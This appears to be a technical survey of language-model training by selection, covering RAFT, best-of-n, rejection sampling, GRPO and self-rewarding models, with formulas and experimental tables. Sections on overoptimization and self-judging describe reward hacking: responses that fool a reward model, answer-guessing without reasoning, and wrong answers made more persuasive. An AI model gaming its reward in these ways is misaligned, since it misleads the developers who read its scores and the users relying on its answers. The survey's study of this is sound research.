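The choice of loss matters too. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_n \| \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so with unlimited capacity and data the policy would match $q_n$. When the policy can't match the target, however, the loss penalizes it heavily for missing responses that selection might pick and only mildly for keeping responses that selection would reject, so the policy ends up too spread out. Sessa and colleagues saw this on a summarization task with best-of-8 as the target, where training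 on the selected samples alone raised the reward ranks of the model's summaries less than objectives that included the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| q_n)$, did.

If fitting is the weak point, it may be better to select at inference time instead. Seamus, Raman and colleagues, in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compared fine-tuning on good examples with best-of-n on a simplified problem, generating strings of bits. Fine-tuning did better as strings got longer, provided the model could represent the target. When it couldn't, best-of-n with an unchanged model sometimes did better, depending on what went wrong. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps best-of-n at inference time and trains the policy to supply good candidates for it. The policy then learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and the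 mix becomes more varied as $n$ grows.

### When the best response only usually wins

The analysis so far assumes that the highest-scoring response is always selected. People choose less consistently, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory that allows for this. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, and later models train on those datasets, forming a RAFT-like loop that nobody designed.

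In their model of curation, a user picks response $y_i$ from $n$ candidates with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + \cdots + e^{r(y_n)}}$$

For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If four pictures have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the user picks the best one 53% of the time, each of the middle ones 20% and the worst 7%. The next model learns the distribution of picked responses exactly.

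Ferbach and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much each round improves the model. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward within the starting model's reach, and let $p_t$ be the policy after $t$ rounds. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

For example, suppose half of the responses have $e^r = 1$ and half have $e^r = 3$. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so with $n = 4$ the bound guarantees that the average rises by at least 0.25, and it actually rises by 0.39. Once 95% of responses have $e^r = 3$, the variance is only 0.19 and the guaranteed gain falls to 0.05.

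The average of $e^r$ cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. Every round with a substantial variance produces a substantial gain, so the variance must eventually shrink to zero. Repeated selection therefore gradually removes the differences in reward that it needs to improve the model.

Which responses survive depends on the reward. Ferbach and colleagues showed that if the starting model has some chance of reaching $r_*$, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to responses with that reward. A finely graded reward model might give its top score to a single response, and the language model would then end up repeating it. A verifier gives every correct solution the same top score, so they would all survive in their original proportions. In theory, then, training on a verifier's verdicts needn't reduce the variety of correct solutions, but comparisons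 with reinforcement learning show that real models do lose entropy.

### Rounds as a weakening KL penalty

For large $n$, each round of soft choice multiplies every response's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. After $t$ rounds, the policy is therefore proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes a reward learned from human preferences minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, and its optimal policy is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Ferbach and colleagues observe that the two policies are the same when $\beta = 1/t$.

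Ten rounds thus correspond to $\beta = 0.1$ and twenty to $\beta = 0.05$. Stopping early acts like a stronger KL penalty, even if the loss contains none. Hard selection weakens this implicit penalty much faster. For a reward of $\log F$, combining the $n^t$ result with Sessa and colleagues' equivalence gives $\beta = 1/(n^t - 1)$. With $n = 4$, the first three rounds correspond to $\beta = 1/3$, $1/15$ and $1/63$.

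Adding reference data in every round keeps the policy from drifting indefinitely. The reference data might be the original human examples or samples from the starting model. If selected responses make up a share $s$ of the training data and reference data the rest, every reference response keeps at least $1-s$ of its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also proved that the KL divergence from the reference stays below a fixed limit in every round if $s$ is less than $1/n$. With $n = 4$ and selected responses making up a tenth of the data, the divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. With $n = 32$, selected responses could make up only about 3% of the data for this limit to apply. Larger shares may well be stable too, but this proof doesn't cover them.

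### Biases grow along with quality

These results hold even if the reward measures nothing worthwhile. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good and equally common, but the reward scores one kind 0.2 too high. Under soft choice with large $n$, each round multiplies the ratio of the overrated kind to the other by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. After ten rounds, the overrated kind makes up 88% of the two combined. Under hard selection, the size of the gap doesn't matter. If these were the only two possible responses, a single round of best-of-4 would reduce the underrated one to about 6%, whether the reward's error was 0.2 or 0.002.

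Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the effect with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and then trained on 2,500 of them, selected by soft choice. The reward came from a separate classifier with 92% accuracy. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced only airplanes, as intended.

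Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others, and the generator's output became more and more uneven across classes as the average reward rose. When the researchers mixed in real photographs, so that selected pictures made up a third of the data, the class proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before leveling off. Small image generators differ greatly from language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the model generates.

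### Overoptimization

A biased reward is one example of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) published the classic study of what happens when selection pushes hard on a proxy, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality at every step would have required huge numbers of human ratings, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimized against the proxy while tracking the gold reward. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that best-of-n is easy to analyze mathematically.

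*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the proxy reward kept rising as optimization got stronger. The gold reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off and fell. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence.

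As with the GSM8K verifier, larger samples contain more bad responses that happen to score well. The effect resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Consider an invented case in which a response's true quality equals its rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless tricks that fool the reward model. Average true quality under best-of-n is then

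$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.99^{\,n+1}$$

A single sample has an average quality of 0.49. Quality peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten samples, then falls to 0.70 with 32. For RAFT with $n = 4$ and exact fitting, quality is 0.76 after the first round, 0.79 after the second, 0.51 after the third and 0.08 after the fourth. Over the same rounds, the average rank under the proxy rises from 0.80 to 0.94, 0.98 and nearly 1, so a developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

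The rise and fall isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so more selection can't hurt. In general, the effect of more selection depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the top-ranked responses.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns as $n$ grows. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem rules out more than one turning point for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score, plus the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good one is 40% with one sample, 61% with three,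 about 10% with 100 and nearly 100% with 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The four patterns cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, which probably includes most practical ones. Still, a developer who sees quality fall can't be certain it will keep falling.

A newer result connects the turning point to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyzed a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a normal distribution and the only information about them is a set of $M$ pairwise comparisons. They proved that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

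$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\}}$$

Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimization risks fitting the proxy's errors.

They tested how the formula depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. This peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Under the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 11%.

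This suggests a rough stopping rule for RAFT. With exact fitting, $t$ rounds move the policy by about $t \log n - 1$ nats, so with 100,000 comparisons and $n = 8$, it would reach the budget of $\log M$ after about six rounds. In practice, each round moves the policy less, which would allow more rounds, but comparisons that are less informative about new prompts would allow fewer. The rule is untested because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

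Another option is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-n multiplies the scores by a constant and then applies the choice rule that Ferbach and colleagues used. A small constant makes the choice almost random, while a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) suggests an intermediate constant when the reward is imperfect, because stronger selection increases both the potential gain and the damage from the proxy's errors. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the best constant, but it needs true rewards for a sample of responses, because analyzing the proxy alone can't reveal where it stops being reliable.

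All of these results also assume a fixed proxy. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the updated policy's responses and retrain the reward model between rounds, which might correct some errors before selection amplifies them. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. When the policy is its own judge, the reward changes every time the policy does, so the proofs no longer apply.

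## Controlled comparisons with reinforcement learning

RAFT discards low-scoring responses, while PPO and GRPO also train on them. A fair test of whether this matters would give both kinds of method the same starting model, prompts and reward. Three studies come close to this, with conflicting results. RAFT beat PPO in 2023 and roughly matched GRPO in 2025, but a close relative of RAFT scored about ten percentage points below GRPO in 2026.

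### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues trained the same LLaMA-7B dialogue model with RAFT and with PPO. The starting model's responses had an average reward-model score of 0.77, compared with 2.08 after PPO and 2.29 after RAFT (with $n = 32$). Both trained models outscored the responses that annotators preferred in the original dataset, which averaged 1.87.

RAFT also reduced the model's general language ability less than PPO did. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. On held-out human-preferred responses, perplexity rose from 3.78 to 4.03 under RAFT and to 4.16 under PPO.

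Those PPO figures come from a run with a KL penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.05, PPO reached a reward of 2.16, slightly above the 2.14 that RAFT earned with $n = 8$, but its perplexity rose to 4.47, compared with RAFT's 3.92. RAFT's advantage therefore depended partly on how many samples it drew and lay partly in its fluency. It also appeared only after substantial training, since Dong and colleagues found no such advantage for rewards below about 1.85.

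The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so a policy that exploited its errors would have looked better than it was. As a check, seven people compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT on 66 prompts and PPO with the 0.1 penalty on 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the 0.05 penalty, they preferred RAFT on 44 and PPO on 32, with 24 ties. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that people preferred RAFT to the stronger PPO model. GPT-4 judged the same comparison 69 to 28 in favor of RAFT. RAFT's responses were about a quarter longer, which may have influenced both the people and GPT-4.

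The training setups weren't equal either. To fit PPO into memory, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, while RAFT updated all 7 billion parameters. They tried three KL penalties and two learning rates for PPO but didn't vary its sampling settings. RAFT was the better choice on that hardware, and it finished in 5 to 7 hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7. But this experiment can't show whether RAFT's learning rule is better.

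### A near tie with GRPO

Xiong and colleagues, who include several of RAFT's original developers, replaced the reward model with a verifier. In each training iteration, they drew 1,024 math problems from a pool of about 860,000 and sampled four responses to each from the current model. They tuned every algorithm separately.

They tested RAFT in its plain form and in a modified form called RAFT++. The modification deals with stale samples. A program usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. RAFT++ tracks the change with a ratio for each token,

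$$s_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. It then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(s_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\;\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y)=\max_i r(x,y_i)\big]$$

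The last factor is 1 if the response has the highest reward for its prompt and 0 otherwise. Clipping confines the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, but because of the minimum, only the upper limit ever takes effect. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a kept response stops influencing training once it is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it. Clipping turned out to be essential, because using the ratio without it gave worse results than plain RAFT. (Read literally, the formula would also keep four wrong answers to the same problem, since they tie for the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues describe RAFT as training only on correct answers, so presumably their program drops these.)

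The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem. REINFORCE, the simplest of the reinforcement learning methods here, weights each response by its raw reward, +1 or −1.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
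| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on one model and 0.8 behind on the other. Differences this small could easily change in repeat runs. Plain RAFT was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind, so the near tie depends on the ratio and the clipping as well as the selected responses.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed sharply around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues think this caused the slowdown, because selection needs varied responses. They tested this on LLaMA by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch. Entropy stabilized, and the model earned a higher reward late in training.

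They also asked why GRPO beats REINFORCE. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE makes them all less likely without indicating what should replace them. Removing such problems from the batch raised the training reward considerably. Neither removing problems with four correct answers nor dividing rewards by their standard deviation helped much. The researchers concluded that GRPO's main strength is that it ignores problems the model fails completely. But they also tried subtracting the mean reward from each response's reward, which gives those problems zero weight too, and it didn't improve the training reward, so ignoring them is probably only part of the explanation.

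Reinforce-Rej builds on these results. It applies REINFORCE after removing problems for which the model's sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect. It matched GRPO while moving the policy less from its starting point. It still learns from wrong answers, but only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

### A ten-point gap

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, reached a different result with an unusually careful design. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses, predictions and success criteria before training began. The task was synthetic, with exact answers. In a typical problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median (652).

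Chaudhry started both methods from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained with LoRA. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the starting model and trained on all the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled 64 new answers from the current model at each step. The main comparison used 73 problems that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, with three random seeds for each method. Chaudhry later added a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with three rounds, each sampling from the latest model.

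In the table, pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. The last two rows are controls that used GRPO on a slightly larger set of 100 problems, with rewards unrelated to correctness.

| Training | Accuracy at temperature 0 | Average of 8 samples | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
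| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for stating an answer | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

GRPO beat one round of rejection sampling by 10.9 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1. It drew more samples in this comparison (19,200 against 14,016), but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where both methods drew the same number. GRPO's answers were longer and were cut off at the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. Under the least favorable assumptions about those answers, GRPO still led by 6 to 8 points.

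One round of rejection sampling didn't improve accuracy at temperature 0, so it may have been a weak version of the method. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each problem set, and only one borrowed recipe for GRPO. The nine scores for the main set ranged from 58% to 66%, but each came from only 100 problems, where chance alone moves a score by about five points. The search could therefore rule out a terrible setting but probably couldn't find the best one.

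The controls show that a model can score higher without reasoning any better. Rewarding it only for stating a final answer raised its average over eight samples to 60.3%, higher than any of the rejection-sampling runs. Those runs may therefore have mostly taught the model to finish its answers properly. On GSM8K, the same control scored 93.2%, as high as GRPO with the real reward. But on the counting task, only the real reward improved accuracy at temperature 0.

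Pass@64 fell slightly under every kind of training. GRPO made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but didn't enable it to solve new ones. The starting model's pass@64 was already 98%, which left little room for improvement.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the starting model scored 29%, rejection sampling between 23% and 30%, and GRPO between 41% and 58%. Rejection sampling may have done worse because it trained mostly on answers to easier problems. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, with no limit per problem, and in a set of 100 problems with a roughly equal mix of difficulties, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard problems.

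When training keeps every correct answer and weights them equally, a problem the model solves in seven of eight attempts counts seven times as much as one it solves in one of eight. GRPO's weights correct this imbalance. If a model solves a share $p$ of its attempts at a problem, each correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The one correct answer to the harder problem gets a weight of 2.65, while the seven correct answers to the easier problem get about 0.38 each, which also adds up to 2.65.

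Chaudhry had predicted that removing the problems the model always or never solved would let rejection sampling recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the reduced set, a difference small enough to be noise. GRPO does this filtering by itself, since a group of eight equal rewards has no effect on training. On the mixed set, the share of such groups rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to over 60% in the last 25. The theory of repeated selection predicts this decline in reward variance.

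### Why positive-only training loses variety

In theory, training only on correct solutions needn't reduce their variety if the model fits them exactly, but real training takes small gradient steps. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two both lead to correct answers. Exact fitting would give those two probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, still two to one. The gradient for each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is the target probability minus the current one. That is +0.067 for the first token and +0.033 for the second, so a single step widens the ratio between them. More steps on the same data would bring the ratio back to two to one, but if the model resamples first, the wider ratio becomes the new target. Chance also reduces variety, because a correct token that the model happens not to sample loses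 probability to one that it does.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning that only raises the probability of correct answers with reinforcement learning that only lowers the probability of wrong ones. Both methods sampled answers from the current model throughout training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, positive-only training improved accuracy on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Negative-only training nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and did at least as well as the original model even with 256 attempts.

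A model can improve even if it trains only on incorrect answers. When training lowers a wrong token's probability, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model's second choice is usually right, making its wrong first choice less likely is enough. Once a mistake becomes rare, training seldom penalizes it, so the rest of the policy stays mostly unchanged.

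*EntroPIC* (2025) shows mathematically that, with right-or-wrong rewards, positive-only training tends to lower entropy and negative-only training tends to raise it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured this effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Final entropy was 0.015 after positive-only training and 0.88 after negative-only training, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for standard GRPO, depending on the number of updates per batch. On five mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 was 68.4% for the model before this training, 67.7% after positive-only training and 73.5% after negative-only training.

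Low entropy explains the poor results over many attempts better than RAFT++'s stall on single attempts. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO with the higher clipping limit that had helped RAFT++. Entropy stayed at 0.54, but average accuracy was 44.0%, while GRPO with the standard limit scored 45.0% at an entropy of 0.018. Using another method to hold entropy near its starting value raised the average only slightly, to 45.4%. Higher entropy may matter more when a method has no negative samples, but its link to accuracy looks weak.

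Learning from wrong answers also doesn't fully protect rare solutions. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) modeled reasoning as a path through a tree with common and rare branches. They proved that RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO can all drive the probability of rare correct paths toward zero if nothing counteracts this. The model then becomes unable to solve problems that only a rare path solves. Adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy problems helps preserve these paths. Bu and colleagues warn against applying results from such a simple model directly to large ones, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the relative performance of PPO and GRPO also tended to fall when models were allowed many attempts.

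### What the rejected responses contribute

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from a simple identity. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its policy is a mixture of two distributions,

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^{+}(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi^{+}$ covers the correct answers and $\pi^{-}$ the wrong ones. The old policy is known and $p$ is easy to estimate, so learning either distribution determines the other. They proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on wrong answers alone leads to the same policy as training on correct answers alone.

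In this ideal case, wrong answers provide extra evidence about the same policy that correct answers point to, not a better one. The extra evidence matters when data is limited, especially on hard problems, where nearly all the samples are wrong. When Chen and colleagues added wrong answers to rejection-sampling fine-tuning in this way, it matched GRPO on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two methods make identical updates when the problems are suitably weighted and each batch is used for only one update.

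How much wrong answers help depends heavily on the starting model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared training on only correct answers, only wrong answers, and both, using three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone improved the reward, though less than training on both. With a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone lowered the reward. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct answers, its reward dropped sharply, then recovered as it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. When it was trained only on wrong answers, its reward never improved steadily, and it eventually produced garbled text.

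Positive-only training reinforces lucky guesses and never penalizes wrong ones. Something similar may have happened to the smallest of three small models that Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained on 1,800 GSM8K problems in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* With RAFT, the responses of this model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps, and its average on five benchmarks fell from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. The reward may have contributed, since it gave a tenth of a point for correct formatting. If every answer to a problem is wrong, RAFT's ranking rule still keeps one that is correctly formatted.

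Training on negative samples also requires a good verifier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its method had the highest average pass@16 of the reinforcement learning methods it compares and ranked first in nine of ten model-benchmark pairs. GRPO ranked first in the tenth, on the benchmark where the verifier caught the smallest share of wrong answers.

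### Can the results be reconciled?

The table compares GRPO with positive-only training, which uses only correct or above-average responses. Scores in different rows come from different tests, so the last column gives the share of GRPO's improvement that positive-only training achieved.

| Study and model | New samples | Before | Positive-only | GRPO | Share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
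| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (RAFT++) | Every batch | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 99% |
| Xiong and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B (RAFT++) | Every batch | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 95% |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Every batch | 20.4 | 42.3 | 45.0 | 89% |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Every batch | 32.8 | 35.7 | 37.3 | 64% |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Every batch | 19.8 | 17.0 | 25.6 | None |
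| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B-Base | Three times | 67.3 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 27% |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B-Base | Once | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 | None |

The most obvious difference is how often each method samples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reusing a fixed set of samples can't improve the policy they came from, and that fresh rounds help most where that policy succeeds rarely but not never. Chaudhry's hard problems fit this description. Going from one round to three closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. However, the three-round version also trained on more samples, and re-running a test on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO used 300 rounds, so sampling at every step might have closed much more of the gap.

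Positive-only training can fail even with fresh samples. Zhu and colleagues sampled from the current model throughout, but positive-only training did not improve Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Negative-only training and GRPO each raised the same model to about 94% on MATH, close to its score with long reasoning turned on. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base also did badly when trained on positive samples alone. Two of the three best results for positive-only training in the table come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The starting model may therefore matter as much as the sampling schedule, though RAFT++'s good result on LLaMA shows that a math specialist isn't required.

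The tasks and the number of problems also differ. Xiong and colleagues drew on 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used at most 100 and trained on the same answers several times. GRPO seems to work well with small datasets, since Jin and colleagues got similar accuracy from about 600 problems and from 17,000, but entropy fell further on less varied data. Positive-only training already loses entropy quickly, so small datasets could hurt it more than GRPO. The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues scored sampled answers and Chaudhry mainly measured accuracy at temperature 0, but Chaudhry's gap is even wider on sampled answers, at 25 points.

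LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap between rejection sampling and GRPO in Chaudhry's comparison. Both methods used it, so it could explain the gap only by hurting rejection sampling more than GRPO. Carrino and colleagues also used LoRA for every method, and on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, positive-only training finished just 1.6 points behind GRPO. But nobody has repeated Chaudhry's comparison with full fine-tuning, so LoRA could still have interacted with the task or the model.

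Two other explanations are still untested on the counting task. One is the excess of easy examples, which a limit on the number of answers per problem would reduce. The other is the loss function, since plain fine-tuning lacks the clipping that gave RAFT++ much of its advantage over RAFT. Running RAFT++ on Chaudhry's problems, with new samples at every step and equal weight for each problem, would test sampling, balance and clipping together. If GRPO still scored ten points higher, the most likely reason would be that it also trains on the rejected responses.

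## Training experiments in which the model judges its own answers

The comparisons between RAFT and reinforcement learning used a fixed reward. Researchers first replaced human raters with a language model, and then had the model in training rate its own answers.

### From a frozen scorer to a self-judge

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model follows a written list of principles to criticize, revise and give feedback on responses. Developers train a reward model on this feedback, then freeze the reward model and use its scores in reinforcement learning, a procedure called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which RLAIF did about as well as training on human feedback.

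A frozen scorer gets neither better nor worse during training. Once the policy writes answers that the scorer can't tell apart, the policy can't learn anything more from the scores. A model that judges its own answers might avoid this limit. In round $t$, the reward is the score that the current policy $\pi_t$ gives when prompted to act as a judge. Training on that reward produces $\pi_{t+1}$, which judges the next round. Judging requires following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also become a better judge. But if training teaches the model a bad habit, it may also start to reward that habit when it judges.

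### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, to answer prompts and to judge answers. The examples came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. About 3,200 examples were for answering and 1,630 were for judging. Open Assistant has rankings but no written evaluations, so the researchers created evaluations by rejection sampling. They had a fine-tuned model write evaluations with scores, and kept those that agreed with the human rankings.

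The resulting model, $M_1$, then went through the following loop.

1. Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5, three times, and a program averages the three scores.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. The program drops the prompt if their scores are equal.
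5. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

Following the judging prompt, the model scores a response by adding up points. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earns a fourth point for being clear, direct and well organized, and a fifth for being expert, with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification before giving the total. Suppose the model scores four responses three times each, and the averages are 4.33 (from scores of 4, 4 and 5), 4.0, 3.67 and 2.67. The first response is paired with the last, and the middle two go unused.

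The wording of this prompt strongly affects how well the model's rankings match people's. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked pairs of responses the same way people did 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt. With a prompt that described five quality levels and asked the model to choose one, agreement was 26.6%, and the model's scores correlated negatively with the human rankings.

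$M_1$ produced 3,964 pairs, which trained $M_2$, and $M_2$ produced 6,942 pairs, which trained $M_3$.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Mean response length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| $M_2$ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| $M_3$ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. $M_3$, whose training began with only a few thousand human-written examples, had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.2%) and an earlier version of GPT-4 (15.8%). But the win rate only measures GPT-4's preferences, and $M_3$'s answers were 2.3 times as long as $M_1$'s. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement.

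The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Each successive model did better against a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. This is some evidence that people like the later models' answers too, but the sample was small, the raters had designed the method, and people can also favor longer answers.

Tests with known answers showed no such improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9%, while on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it stayed at about 69%. Training seems to have improved how the model presents what it knows, without adding knowledge or mathematical skill. Yuan and colleagues suggest much the same, and point out that Open Assistant contains few reasoning problems. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*,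 Zhou (2026) found that training a model on its own verdicts can make its wrong answers more persuasive.

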